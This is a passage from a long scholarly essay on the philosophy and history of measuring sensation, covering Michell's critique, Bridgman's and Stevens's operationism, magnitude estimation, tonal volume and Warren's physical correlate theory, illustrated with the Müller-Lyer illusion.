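Besides declaring that such a condition exists, the psychologist has to describe it in quantitative terms specific enough to turn out wrong. Larroulet Philippi's model for this is earthquake measurement. Older scales, such as Mercalli's, ranked earthquakes by a mixture of effects, including general panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground. In 1935 Charles Richter proposed that a single quantity determined the largest swing recorded by one type of seismometer, once other influences were allowed for. He corrected for distance and used only Southern California data to keep the other influences roughly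 constant. His proposal could have turned out wrong, because it implied that stations in different places should give the same earthquake the same magnitude, and that the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should not depend on how far away the station was.

The Lexile programme for reading ability attempts something similar. It calculates a question's difficulty from sentence length and word rarity, so researchers can check whether easy and hard questions yield the same ability estimate for the same student. Larroulet Philippi does not claim that the programme has succeeded, and he thinks such work is rare in the human sciences. Michell (2008) wrote in *Is psychometrics pathological science?* that he knew of no research programme dedicated to testing whether psychological attributes are quantities.

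A comparable proposal for perceived length would be that one quantity underlies people's matches, their verbal estimates and the felt weight of objects, and that all three should yield the same value. The solid bars with arrowheads show how such a proposal could fail, because their felt weight changed more than their illusory length seemed to warrant.

### From hotter and colder to degrees

Optimists often appeal to the history of temperature to argue that psychology may be at an earlier stage of measurement. At first, people could only rank things as hotter or colder, even with the earliest instruments, thermoscopes. Measurement took centuries to develop, and no single experiment established that temperature has amounts. The philosophers Hasok Chang and David Sherry have described how confidence grew gradually as investigators proposed relations between temperature and other quantities,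 protected their instruments from changes in air pressure and differences between flasks, and made predictions that came out approximately right.

Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, share Luchetti's hope that repeated correction can work for the senses as it did for temperature. Their main example is smell. In a test common in North America, people scratch and sniff forty samples and get one overall score. A test from central Europe gives separate scores for how faint an odour people can detect, how well they tell odours apart and how well they name them. The separate scores matter because patients with damage from brain surgery had trouble identifying odours although their detection thresholds were unchanged.

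This is progress, but it offers little support for a single quantity, because it suggests that what looked like one ability is several. The tests also measure how well people perform, so they leave open whether the experienced strength of a smell comes in amounts.

Michell replies to the argument from temperature that we can't infer anything about other attributes from the fact that one turned out to be a quantity. We also call some prisons more secure than others and some songs more romantic. If we looked closely at prisons, we might find that different factors make them secure at each level, with no common unit. Temperature is an example chosen with hindsight, because we already know that measuring it worked. The analogy does show that psychologists' failure so far to find amounts of sensation is only weak evidence that there are none, but it gives no reason to expect them.

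Michell goes further and treats heterogeneous order as the default for whatever mental tests assess, leaving psychometricians to prove otherwise. That seems reasonable for a test whose questions call for visibly different skills, but it is less convincing for perceived length, where nobody has identified differences in kind.

### Experiences without amounts and numbers without a quantity

If the objection succeeds, the dualist must stop treating the experience as a quantity. The line with outspread fins still looks longer, and the way it looks may still be private. The Müller-Lyer match is also unaffected, because it requires only that the two lines look equally long. But the dualist can no longer claim that the fins add five noticeable steps' worth of perceived length. Likewise, if pain has only an order, one of two patients who give their pain the same rating may really be in more pain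 than the other, but there is no fact about whether it is *much* more.

Someone who regards S as a useful fiction has less need for sensations to come in amounts. A fictional S can have ratios even if no sensation does, just as the average household can have 2.3 members although no actual household does.

Behaviourists, who never believed in inner amounts, can still assign numbers by a rule, much as von Kries allowed. The danger is in taking those numbers as evidence that the amounts exist. Michell separates finding out whether an attribute has amounts from devising a way to measure them, and argues that psychology's definition of measurement obscures the first task. In physics, measuring something means finding its ratio to a unit. Of 44 books Michell examined in the psychology library of a large European university, 39 followed S. S. Stevens in defining measurement as assigning numbers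 or something similar to things according to a rule, and none of the 44 gave a definition resembling the one in physics.

Scoring mild, moderate and severe pain as 1, 2 and 10 is measurement by the psychologists' definition, and so is scoring them as 1, 9 and 10. Suppose that treatment A leaves two patients in moderate pain, while treatment B leaves one in mild pain and one in severe pain. B's average score is 5.5 under either rule. A's average is 2 under the first rule, which makes A the better treatment, and 9 under the second, which makes it the worse one. Both rules put the three pains in the right order. If pain has only an order, no fact about the patients' pain makes one rule more correct than the other.

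## Defining the quantity by the procedure that measures it

Von Kries asked what it could mean for one pain to be ten times as strong as another. In the 1930s some psychologists adopted operationism, the doctrine that the procedure used to measure a scientific concept also defines it. This makes von Kries's question easy to answer, because the procedure for measuring pain determines what "ten times as strong" means. Applied to perceived length, operationism gives the most worked-out version of the behaviourist reading. S is then just how people respond in some length-judging task, and it has ratios if their responses do.

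### A separate length for every method

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed the idea for physicists in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, recounts that Bridgman blamed the downfall of Newtonian physics on concepts such as absolute time, which Newton had not tied to any measurement. Bridgman's remedy was to define a concept as "nothing more than a set of operations".

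Bridgman's example was length. We can measure the distance between two posts with a ruler, by triangulation or by radar. The ruler method assumes that the ruler keeps its size as we move it. Triangulation also assumes that space obeys Euclid's geometry, and radar assumes that the signal travels in a straight line at a constant speed. Nobody can lay a ruler between two stars, and inside an atom any measurement of length depends heavily on optics and electromagnetic theory. Bridgman concluded that ruler length, triangulated length and radar length are different concepts.

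L. J. Russell objected in 1928 that defining a quantity by its measuring procedure makes agreement between methods meaningless. If a ruler and triangulation both give 37 metres, the match should impress us no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest both reading 37. It is also unclear where to stop distinguishing quantities, because two rulers are two procedures, and so is one ruler used in two places. Green adds that Bridgman himself called some operations better than others. Most people would say that an electronic watch measures time better than a clockwork one, but that makes sense only if both watches are measuring the same thing.

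This problem causes physicists little trouble, because a ruler and triangulation give nearly the same length wherever both work. Psychologists had less reason to expect their own procedures to agree.

### Public operations at Harvard

The philosopher Herbert Feigl, a member of the Vienna Circle, came to Harvard in 1930 and drew the attention of its psychologists, including Edwin Boring and his students B. F. Skinner and S. S. Stevens, to their colleague's book. In two papers of 1935, Stevens argued that a psychological concept is scientifically respectable if some procedure leads people to make consistent discriminations. He later ranked operations by how basic they are. If two observers disagree about whether a man is angry, they can ask whether he is violent, then whether his movements are sudden, and finally whether he moved at all.

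Part of the appeal was that it might end arguments that introspection had failed to settle. Isaac (2017), in *Hubris to humility*, gives the example of primary colours. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz argued for three primitive colour sensations, because of how coloured lights mix, and Ewald Hering argued for four, partly because of the colours people see in afterimages. Their successors went on debating which colours were simple, although nobody had a test for simplicity. Boring wrote that the problem "was never settled. It simply disappeared." The physiological part of the dispute did get an answer, and both men could be right, because there can be three processes in the eye and a different set in the brain that matches Hering's four colours.

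Stevens saw that an experimenter can't assume a participant shares their meaning of "long" or "loud", because what someone means by a word depends on how they learned it. His solution was to teach by example. An experimenter can explain a musical fifth to a novice by playing one and saying that it is a fifth. If instructions fail, the experimenter can reward the participant only for the desired response, much as one would train an animal. Isaac calls this the "hubris" of operationism, because the experimenter must already have the concept and then shape the participant to fit it.

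Bridgman did not accept the psychologists' insistence on public data. In a 1945 symposium in the *Psychological Review*, Boring wrote that science does not consider private data, while Bridgman held that the most important part of science is private. He considered feeling a toothache and watching someone wince to be different operations, and thought that treating them as equivalent went against the whole operational approach. Noticing that a line looks longer to you is likewise a different operation from recording someone else's key press. Operationism leads to the behaviourist reading only if we add that the defining operations must be public.

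### Whether anyone had measured loudness

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether "quantitative estimates of sensory events" were possible. It became known as the Ferguson Committee, after its chairman. Its 1938 interim report recorded mostly disagreement. For the final report of 1940, the 19 members argued over the sone scale of loudness, which Stevens and Hallowell Davis had published in 1938. On this scale, a tone of two sones should sound twice as loud as a tone of one sone.

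The physicist Norman Campbell thought any such scale must meet two requirements, one concerning order and the other addition, which Reese (1943) explains in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*. The first requires experiments to show that the things measured form an order, and that things that count as equal behave alike in comparisons with everything else. Hardness can fail even this requirement, because some minerals that cannot scratch each other, and so should be equally hard, differ in their power to scratch a third.

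For addition, the experimenter needs a way of combining two things so that their amounts add up. With rods, we choose one and call it 1, find another that matches it, and lay the two end to end. A rod that matches the pair is 2, a rod that matches two of those is 4, and so on. Joining rods has to pass several tests:

- Adding a rod always makes the total longer.
- The order in which we join the rods makes no difference.
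- We can replace any rod with an equal one.
- It does not matter which rods we join first.

Only when the rods have passed does "4 is twice 2" express something we have found out about them.

Campbell accepted that playing one tone to each ear at the same time would count as combining tones. It would then take experiments to find out whether loudness passed the tests. But the committee could not agree on whether measurement always requires a physical combination of this kind. One member, R. J. Bartlett, said that if it does, the intensity of sensation cannot be measured. The physicist J. Guild had taken the strictest position in 1938. He thought that calling the psychologists' methods measurement would destroy the word's meaning, so that "our pockets have been picked of a useful coin". In its final report, the committee wrote that some members, perhaps all, might change their minds if new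 facts came to light, but that no experimental method then in general use could establish facts of the right kind.

Reese argued that physical combination was not among the logical requirements. Physicists had found it useful so often that they took it to be essential. Resistances add up when an electrician connects them in series but not in parallel, and one has to try it to find out. Two coils in series can have more or less inductance than the sum of their separate inductances, because each coil affects the other. We can also add a group of objects in New York to a group in London without moving either. Reese concluded that an operation counts as addition if it passes the tests.

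This is a good argument against ruling out the measurement of sensation in advance. It does not show that anyone had measured loudness, because someone still had to find an operation that passed.

Guild's account of temperature gave psychologists another way to defend their scales. He said that we decide to treat equal expansions of mercury as equal rises in temperature, and that it is meaningless to ask whether they really are equal, because the decision defines what we mean by temperature. A psychologist could say the same about loudness and sones. Guild would have answered that neither is measurement in the strict sense, but he was willing to call temperature measurable in the ordinary, broad sense because physicists could discover laws connecting the defined scale to other things. By that standard, whether the sone scale measures loudness would depend on what people could discover with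 it.

### From laws to rules

Stevens replied to the committee in 1946 with the definition that most of the books in Michell's survey follow. Campbell had defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to scientific laws. Stevens required only that the numerals follow a rule, which anyone can adopt without first discovering that a law holds. The sone scale could now count as measurement without proof that loudnesses add up, and the question became which of Stevens's types of scale it was. His types even included nominal scales, in which numerals only label classes, like the numbers on football shirts.

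Michell argues that this definition caught on because it suited psychologists. It seemed to remove a difficulty they had faced since Fechner, which had become pressing in the 1940s, by letting them skip the question of whether sensations come in amounts.

A strict operationist can reply to Michell that if the procedure defines loudness, there is no further attribute behind the numbers whose structure anyone has failed to check. But Stevens could use this defence only if he stopped talking about sensations as something his numbers might represent correctly or incorrectly, and he was never really willing to do that.

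### Asking people for numbers

In the 1950s Stevens developed magnitude estimation, a method in which people assign numbers to stimuli in proportion to how strong or large they seem. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes two versions of the method and lists the visual length of lines among the attributes for which it had worked well.

An experimenter might begin by showing a 100 mm line and telling the participant to call it 10. The experimenter then shows other lines in an irregular order, and the participant gives each a number in proportion to how long it looks. Someone might call a 50 mm line 5, a 200 mm line 20 and a 400 mm line 40. In the other version, the experimenter provides no standard, and participants choose their own starting number. The experimenter then takes the median answer for each line, because an occasional participant may give answers arbitrarily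 far from the rest.

The final step is to find a curve that fits the medians. Stevens found that a power law usually does:

R = kLⁿ

Here R is the number people give, L is the physical length, and k and n are constants. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line, log R = log k + n log L, whose slope is n. In the example the answers double whenever the length doubles, so n is 1, and k is 0.1. If the experimenter had told people to call the first line 50, k would be 0.5 and n would still be 1.

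Real judgements of length come close to this. Ross noted that they tend to give a straight-line relation, so people call a 200 mm line about twice as long as a 100 mm line. But Stevens gives very different exponents for other senses, about 0.3 for loudness and about 3.5 for electric current through the fingers.

| What people judge | Exponent | Their number when the stimulus doubles | Stimulus needed to double their number |
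|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a line | about 1 | 2 times as large | 2 times the length |
| Loudness of a sound | about 0.3 | 1.2 times as large | 10 times the energy |
| Strength of an electric shock | about 3.5 | 11 times as large | 1.2 times the current |

By 1958 Stevens thought the power law held for at least 16 kinds of perception.

People can also do the task in reverse, adjusting a line to fit a number the experimenter names. Stevens hoped that the errors of the two methods would cancel out. He also described a version without numbers, in which participants would see two lines and adjust two lights until the ratio of their apparent brightnesses matched the ratio of the lines' apparent lengths. The exponent for brightness is also about 0.3, so participants shown lines of 100 and 200 mm should set the lights to intensities in a ratio of about 1 to 10. These matches depend only on the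 ratio of the two exponents, so exponents of 2 for length and 0.6 for brightness would lead to the same settings as 1 and 0.3.

Stevens described the subject matter of psychophysics as a relation between stimulus and response, with no third term for sensation. The power law for length fits that description, since the length L and the response R are both public. Yet he read it as a law about sensations, like Brentano's, and concluded that Fechner's logarithmic law was false. That conclusion again assumes that people's answers are proportional to the magnitude of the sensation, S. An operationist can make this true by defining S as the numbers people give. But Fechner did not define S that way, so he and the operationist would be talking about different things, and the finding would not refute him.

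### What the definition gains and what it gives up

Defining the quantity this way had considerable practical benefits. Another laboratory can repeat a magnitude estimation experiment with the same lines and instructions. If the results differ, the two groups can compare their methods instead of arguing over who has the better introspection. According to Stevens, the sone scale also helped acoustical engineers predict from physical measurements how loud a complex noise would sound.

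The main drawback of defining a quantity by a procedure is that nobody can then say the procedure measures it wrongly. R. Duncan Luce gives the example of defining anxiety as skin resistance. Sweat lowers the electrical resistance of the skin, and people sweat when they are anxious, but they also sweat in a hot room. Under this definition, the heat has made them more anxious, so we can't say that it distorted the measurement.

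Similarly, participants who estimate the lengths of lines in numbers may well prefer round ones, and call a line 20 when 18 would be closer to how it looks. An operationist who defines perceived length by these numbers must say that the line's perceived length is 20, and cannot appeal to how the line looks to correct the estimate.

Each new procedure also defines a new quantity. Suppose that people match a 100 mm line with outspread fins to a 110 mm line with folded fins, an illusion of 10%, but that their numerical estimates put it at 15%. Most psychologists would want to know which figure is closer to the truth, or what has biased one of them. On Bridgman's original view, the two procedures measure different perceived lengths, so the discrepancy needs no explanation. Stevens didn't apply this view consistently. When people chose midpoints between two loudnesses that were lower than their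 magnitude estimates predicted, he called the difference a systematic error.

The editor of the 1945 symposium asked the participants whether two different operations could define the same concept. Boring said they could once someone had established that the two were equivalent. Bridgman thought it was never safe to assume so. Harold Israel, a critic of operationism, said they never could, and that the doctrine therefore multiplies concepts. Boring's position is the most workable, and it partly answers Russell's objection about the two readings of 37. If two ways of judging length agree across hundreds of lines, an operationist can report the agreement as a regularity in behaviour, but can't explain it by saying that both methods measure the same thing.

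### The apparent size of a sound

Psychologists once devoted a good deal of work to tonal volume, their term for how large or spread out a sound seems, as distinct from how loud it is. Carl Stumpf observed in 1883 that low tones seem bigger than high ones, and William James remarked in 1890 that loud sounds seem bigger than quiet ones. Isaac uses the history of tonal volume to examine operationism.

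The early question was whether a tone's volume was distinct from its pitch and loudness. Edward Titchener thought the way to settle this was to change the volume while keeping pitch and loudness fixed. This proved impossible with pure tones. Pure tones of the same duration can differ only in frequency and energy, and changing either one affects pitch, loudness and volume together. There was some indirect evidence that volume was distinct, however. G. J. Rich found in 1916 that the smallest noticeable changes in volume did not coincide with those in pitch, and H. M. Halverson reported a similar result for loudness in 1924.

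In 1934 Stevens reversed Titchener's test by asking whether volume could stay constant while pitch and loudness changed. He found that it could, because a higher tone seems smaller but more energy makes it seem larger again. A tone of one frequency can therefore match a tone of another in volume. The matching combinations of frequency and energy form a curve of equal volume, which differs from the curves of equal pitch and equal loudness. Stevens also found a fourth set of curves, for how compact a tone seems, and named that attribute density. In 1935 he presented his work on tones as a model for defining psychological concepts operationally.

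Later results were just as orderly. In 1949 Garth Thomas trained novices and extended the curves of equal volume over a much wider range. In 1962 Herbert Terrace and Stevens played listeners a reference tone, told them its volume was 10, and had them assign numbers to the volume of other tones. The numbers agreed fairly well with Thomas's curves. In 1965 Stevens and two colleagues found that loudness is proportional to volume multiplied by density, as mass is for physical objects.

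Other laboratories had trouble measuring volume from the start. In 1929 Ralph Gundlach's participants told him that matching the volumes of widely separated pitches was impossible. In 1934 Paul Zoll compared the published thresholds with his own, found that they varied between laboratories and conditions, and concluded that volume was not a legitimate scientific concept. W. L. Gulick, who still worked on volume in 1971, dismissed such failures, arguing that the experimenters had not instructed their listeners carefully enough.

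Gulick's defence follows from Stevens's method. If the right training is part of the procedure, then people without it have not measured volume, and their results cannot count against it. But almost any failure to replicate can be explained away like this.

The listeners' reports to Rich suggest that training contributed a lot to their judgments. One judged volume by imagining the shape of his mouth or chest as he sang the tone, another relied mostly on visual images, and a third thought about the size of the vessel the sound might come from. With practice, their answers converged into a fairly uniform pattern. Boring could reply that the ability to learn such a pattern is itself a fact about the nervous system. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than that tones already have a volume for people without the training.

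Boring also accepted that a sensation can in principle have any number of attributes. If people could learn to match tones in twenty different ways, tones would have twenty attributes. He thought that only the finite capacity of the nervous system and people's difficulty in keeping so many attributes apart would limit the number.

Interest in volume faded anyway. A 1978 handbook of hearing gave it one sentence, and more recent textbooks leave it out. There were probably several reasons. David Perrott and colleagues found in 1980 that longer sounds seem wider, and suggested that earlier experimenters had got conflicting results because they had not controlled for duration. Stevens had guessed that volume depends on how widely a tone excites the fibres of the inner ear, but the idea proved unproductive. Isaac thinks the most important reason was a change in how psychologists look for attributes.

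### Attributes that nobody names in advance

In 1962 Roger Shepard published a version of multidimensional scaling, a method for working out how many attributes people use when they compare things. The experimenter need not mention any attribute. People judge how similar the items in each pair are, and a computer represents the items as points, with more similar items closer together. For n items, n − 1 dimensions are always enough to do this. The program then stretches the large distances and shrinks the small ones, keeping them in very nearly the same order, to flatten the points into fewer dimensions. It stops when removing another dimension would change that order too much.

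Plain lines that differ only in length should fit along a single dimension, even if nobody has told the participants to think about length.

Shepard tried the method on data that Gösta Ekman had collected in 1954. Ekman had shown 31 people pairs of coloured lights and asked them to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 4. His own analysis gave five basic colour sensations. Shepard found that two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation, and that the colours formed a circle much like the colour wheel. Ekman and Shepard could disagree about the number of basic colours and compare how well their models fitted the same data, even though Boring had regarded that number as a question without clear meaning.

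The method produces definite distances from only the rank order of judgements, which Shepard admitted looks like getting something for nothing. It works because there are far more pairs than items. Ten items form 45 pairs, and ranking 45 distances leaves little room to vary the positions of the ten points. This does not answer the quantity objection by itself, because the method assumes that dissimilarity behaves like distance in a space, and a critic could ask for evidence of that.

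Boring had already noted that any two of the four attributes of a pure tone determine the other two. Two dimensions should therefore be enough, and Isaac conjectures that they are pitch and loudness, since people notice loudness easily but need training to judge volume consistently. The scaling studies he cites addressed different questions about sound. One found that representing musical pitch takes five dimensions when listeners hear tones after a melody or a scale. Others were about why instruments playing the same note sound different, and the only further attribute they clearly established was brightness.

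Redundancy alone is not a reason to drop volume rather than another attribute. If loudness is volume times density, we could just as well keep volume and loudness and calculate density. Shepard's method doesn't settle the choice either, because it leaves open which directions in the space to treat as basic. The evidence against volume is that people don't seem to rely on it until someone teaches them to. A behaviourist can accept this evidence because it concerns behaviour, but accepting it means giving up Stevens's original test, under which a consistent response after training was enough.

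### Operational definitions without operationism

Bridgman never liked the name operationism, and in 1954 he wrote, "I feel as if I have created a Frankenstein". Philosophers of science had largely abandoned the doctrine by then. Carl Hempel, for example, argued that the meaning of scientific terms must stay partly open, because if we define a concept completely by the procedures we already use, there is nothing left to discover about it.

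Psychologists kept the vocabulary of operationism. Green took 20 research-methods textbooks more or less at random from the shelves of two university libraries, and 19 of them treated operational definitions as central to good science. Seventeen of those 19 gave little or no attention to the doctrine's problems.

Green's explanation is partly that the term had changed its meaning. A student studying anger might define it operationally as loudness of voice or blood pressure. Bridgman would have replaced anger with that measurement, but Green thinks most psychologists believe anger is a real state and use the measurement as indirect evidence of it. He traces this reversal to Edward Tolman, who in the 1930s attached operations to mental states, which he called intervening variables, while quietly continuing to believe the states were real.

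The doctrine also met a need Bridgman had not had in mind. Boring had written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and the historian Tim Rogers suggests that operationism gave psychologists a name for this existing defence of intelligence testing. Green points out that nobody doubted that length exists and that rulers measure it, so Bridgman could ask what the concept means. But people did doubt that intelligence was a measurable thing, and defining it by a test does not settle that doubt.

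Some psychologists defended operational definitions simply because they were useful. Howard Kendler, replying to a critic in the early 1980s, said they need no philosophical justification. George Rosenwald thought they appealed to researchers, especially in social psychology, because researchers hoped they would make a confusing subject simple enough to control. He described a cycle in which critics attack a study's operational definition, the researcher repeats the experiment with a new one, and the critics attack that too.

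The cycle makes sense only if both sides have some idea of what the definitions keep failing to capture. In this looser sense, a researcher can define perceived length operationally as the setting of a slider and still discover that the slider measures it poorly.

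## Reports as judgements of physical objects

A slider setting can be a poor measure of perceived length only if there is a true value for it to differ from. A setting can certainly differ from the physical length of the line, and some philosophers and psychologists think that reports of length are only about that length. On their view, someone who calls a line ten centimetres long is judging the line, and is right if it measures ten centimetres with a ruler. They hold that no inner quantity S comes between the physical length L and the response R, so there is no psychophysical function to look for.

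This resembles the behaviourist reading, but a behaviourist takes talk of perceived length to be about responses. Here the responses are themselves about the line, so they can be true or false.

### Loudness as a feature of sounds

In *The Measurement of Sensation* (1970), the philosopher C. Wade Savage argued that loudness, pitch and brightness are physical attributes of sounds and lights. People usually call loudness psychological on the grounds that it would disappear if there were no listeners. In passages quoted in a 1971 review in The New York Review of Books, Savage replies that without perceivers nobody would perceive loudness or know anything about it, but that the same is true of space, time and mass. He concludes that this no more makes loudness subjective than it does mass.

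The parallel works for our knowledge of these quantities, but it is weaker for the quantities themselves. Two tones can carry the same energy and differ in loudness because human ears are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. A species with different ears would rank the tones differently, whereas the ranking of objects by mass does not depend on a species' senses. Savage could reply that loudness is a physical feature that only creatures with our ears have reason to single out. Similarly, it is a fact about chemistry that chocolate poisons dogs in amounts that are harmless to people.

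Savage also thought that loudness was measurable by Norman Campbell's strict standard, which requires a physical operation of addition, and that pitch was measurable by other methods. The results would be laws of physics and would have no bearing on the relation between mind and body.

That leaves psychophysics with what Savage called perceptual abilities. An experimenter measures stimuli, collects people's responses and analyses the results statistically. If a person can just tell a 100 mm line from a 102 mm one, the only lengths measured are those of the lines. The 2% difference describes how well the person tells lengths apart, much as a time of 14 seconds describes how well they run 100 metres.

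Savage accused S. S. Stevens of being a disguised follower of Fechner because Stevens kept speaking of "psychological magnitudes" after defining them by behaviour. Stevens denied it, but the reviewer for The New York Review of Books thought the challenge had pushed him to state a more careful position, closer to Savage's. The reviewer also doubted that Savage had clearly explained how he differed from an ordinary behaviourist. Savage wrote that there is "no gulf between response and stimulus", which taken literally seems to make the organism just another part of its environment.

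Savage's proposal fits threshold experiments well, but how it applies to magnitude estimation is less clear. If people who call one sound half as loud as another are judging a physical feature of the sounds, we would like to know which feature, and why a tenth of the energy should count as half.

### Judging loudness by distance

In *Measurement of Sensory Intensity* (1981) and elsewhere, the psychologist Richard Warren argued that people cannot judge amounts of sensation at all. According to his physical correlate theory, people asked to do so instead estimate a physical dimension that, in their experience, has regularly changed with the stimulus. For loudness and brightness, this dimension is distance.

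When the distance from a sound's source doubles in the open, its intensity falls to a quarter, a drop of 6 decibels. The intensity of the light on a page also falls to a quarter when we double the page's distance from a small lamp. So a listener who judges loudness by distance should pick, as half as loud, the tone that would arrive from twice as far away, at a quarter of the intensity. This gives a power law with an exponent of 0.5, since the square root of a quarter is a half. People need not work this out or know that they are using distance.

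Some of the evidence comes from people who have learned an unusual physical scale. In *Re: Frequency to Mel Formula* (2009), a message to an email list for hearing researchers, Warren recounts that three laboratories had trouble with listeners who had used sound-level meters. These listeners heard half the decibels as half the loudness, even when they tried to ignore the meter scale. To them, 30 decibels seemed half as loud as 60, although it has only a thousandth of the energy. Warren's distance rule would put half the loudness of 60 decibels at 54 decibels, and Stevens's exponent of 0.3 would put it at 50.

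Something similar happened with light. In a 1958 experiment, undergraduates judged a light to be half as bright when it had a quarter of the luminance, as the distance rule requires. A researcher in visual physiology with long experience of using a light meter chose half the luminance, although he was trying to judge how bright the light looked.

Using a meter had probably changed the listeners' understanding of "half" more than their sensations. This casts doubt on whether the exponents describe sensation, but someone who believes in S can accept this explanation. In the notation of the chain, the meter users had learned a different response function g, and their S may have been the same as everyone else's.

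Pitch has a different correlate. In *pitch*, another message to the list, Warren (1998) suggests that people asked for half the pitch of a tone rely on the octave, the basic unit of musical scales. Moving down an octave halves the frequency. In a 1965 experiment by R. J. Siegel, people chose on average 48.9% of the original frequency for tones within the range of orchestral instruments. The fit was looser outside the middle of the range, where they chose 60% for a tone of 92 Hz and 43% for one of 9,200 Hz. This pattern makes sense if musical experience guides the answers, since people hear few melodies at 9,200 Hz.

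Length should be the easiest case for the theory, because people can estimate it without a stand-in. Their estimates should then double when the line's length doubles, as they roughly do in Stevens's experiments.

### Replies to Warren

Among the commentaries on Warren's 1981 article, Zuriff's *Magnitude estimation* (1981) defended one of Warren's claims. In *Warren's physical correlate theory*, Donald Dorfman (1981) accepted that the theory was helpful for loudness and brightness, but thought it would almost certainly fail as a general account. To succeed, it would need a physical correlate for every attribute that has given orderly results with Stevens's methods. Electric shock is a difficult case because few people have had the chance to learn which physical dimension goes with a stronger current.

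Pain raises another problem for this view, which helps explain why Warren restricted his claim to the senses that inform us about our surroundings. Someone with a severe headache and no bodily damage is not mistaken about how much pain they are in, as they would be if a report of pain were a judgement about damage to the body.

A second problem is the one in Dorfman's subtitle, "Correlation does not imply causation". In an experiment by Stevens and Guirao, people heard noises and tones through headphones and estimated their loudness and apparent distance. The two estimates varied inversely, as Warren's theory would lead us to expect. But the listeners had only the sound level at their ears to go on, so each estimate could have depended on that level separately, without anyone using distance to judge loudness.

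The measurements do not settle the matter either. Warren's rule requires a quarter of the intensity for half the loudness, while Stevens found about a tenth. Warren recommended asking each participant for only one judgement, to avoid the biases that build up over a series. His defenders might also point out that people misjudge distance. Kolarik, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Compression may be a general tendency of auditory distance judgments*, note that people increasingly underestimate the distance of sounds as they get farther away. If judged distance grows as the 0.6 power of real distance, a sound has to be about 3.2 times as far away to seem twice as far. Its intensity then falls to about a tenth, which is Stevens's figure. The theory could therefore fit either result, which makes both results weaker evidence for it.

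### An error that becomes the normal case

Edward Titchener, who trained people to describe their own sensations, warned them against describing the object instead, which he called the stimulus error. For example, someone who has measured the two Müller-Lyer lines might be asked how long each appears and answer that they are the same, which is true of the lines but not of how they look. Edwin Boring devoted an article to the error in 1921.

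By Titchener's standard, the listeners with sound-level meters were making this mistake, and the laboratories were right to exclude them. Warren's theory implies that they were estimating a physical quantity, as everyone does, and that the experimenters noticed only because their scale was unusual. The undergraduates who chose a quarter of the light were also estimating something physical. Their answers agreed because they had similar experience of lamps and distance, and this agreement made them seem to be reporting a common sensation. On this account, any error was made by the psychologists who took the answers for measurements of sensation.

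It seems questionable to exclude the people whose answers most obviously follow a physical scale and then treat the remaining answers as free of such influence. Still, the exclusions may have been justified, because the experiments don't rule out that a meter interferes with an ability to report sensation that other people really have.

### Which object people judge

If loudness judgements are about something physical, listeners could be judging the sound as it leaves the source or as it reaches their ears. Berthomieu, Koehl and Paquier (2021), in *A Review of How Focus Affects Loudness*, describe how these judgements can differ. A distant siren may be weak at the ear, but listeners can still recognise it as powerful.

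Mohrmann had people adjust two sound sources at different distances until they were equally loud. Their settings depended heavily on distance when he asked them to attend to the impact at the ear, but not when he asked about the sound at the source. Honda and colleagues found a similar difference without mentioning sources or ears. They asked people to match the loudness of a musical instrument either by adjusting a loudspeaker or by playing a small wind keyboard as loudly as the musician had played. Distance affected the matches less when people played the keyboard.

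Listeners cannot always choose which object to judge. Rosenblum and Fowler showed videos of people speaking and clapping, and told viewers to rate loudness only by what they heard. The ratings still rose with the effort visible in the video. Yet when Berthomieu and colleagues asked people to rate the sound at their ears from sources 1 to 16 metres away, the ratings did not depend on whether the sources were visible.

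These results fit the idea that people estimate physical quantities, but they complicate Savage's claim that loudness is a physical attribute, because at least two attributes could be the one he means. The results are also compatible with loudness being a sensation. Berthomieu and colleagues define it as the magnitude of an auditory sensation, and take the experiments to show that this sensation depends on what listeners focus on. An instruction might change how a sound seems, or only which question the listener answers.

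Reports about the length of lines are ambiguous in the same way. A short line on a page and a long one on a far wall can span the same angle at the eye, so "equally long" might mean equal in physical length or equal in that angle.

Gregory Lockhead (1992), in *Psychophysical scaling*, objected more broadly to models that treat a response as a function of the intensity of one attribute and leave out everything else except simple biases. He thought that people first take in the whole object in relation to its surroundings, and only then assess the attribute they were asked about.

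Part of his evidence was that nothing is visible if the light reaching the eye never changes. An image held still on the retina fades, although its intensity stays the same. He also cited classification experiments in which attributes combine into new properties that the separate attributes do not describe. And the judged loudness of a tone depends on how much it differs from the previous tone in both pitch and loudness.

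Lockhead argued that ordinary scaling experiments hide this by keeping the context constant. If every light appears on the same background, a more intense light also differs more from the background, so nobody can tell whether people are judging the intensity or the difference. The same would be true of lines on a screen 400 mm wide, where doubling a line from 100 to 200 mm also takes it from a quarter of the screen's width to half. An experimenter would have to change the width of the screen to separate judgements of length from judgements of proportion.

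This is a good reason to distrust simple laws that link one attribute to one number, but it does not remove S, because in Lockhead's account people ultimately still assess the attribute. He argued that adding variables to the usual model would not fix it, because some factors do not combine linearly. But a function can take the surroundings as an input without being linear, and the Müller-Lyer figure already required f to have such an input. Reeves (1995), in *Psychophysical scaling: A conditional defense of R=f(I)*, held that psychologists can construct scales from suitable data under suitable restrictions, but he agreed with the sceptics that these scales do not justify belief in privileged internal sensations.

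### When the judgement is false

A person who says that the outspread-fin line is the longer of two equal Müller-Lyer lines makes a false report, if the report concerns only the physical lines. The error is systematic, since nearly everyone errs in the same direction, and a volunteer who sets the folded-fin line to 110 mm to match a 100 mm line with outspread fins will set it to about the same length the next day.

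One of two equal lines can look longer without anything actually being longer. An old argument for inner quantities assumes that something must be longer, and concludes that it must be something inner because neither physical line is longer than the other. But a clock that is ten minutes fast consistently shows the wrong time, and we do not have to suppose that it contains an inner time which it shows correctly.

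A judgement can be regularly wrong for a similar reason. The person has a disposition to misjudge lines with fins, and the 10% describes that disposition. We can state it entirely in physical lengths, without positing an inner length of 110 units: the person treats a 100 mm line with these fins as they would treat a 110 mm line without them.

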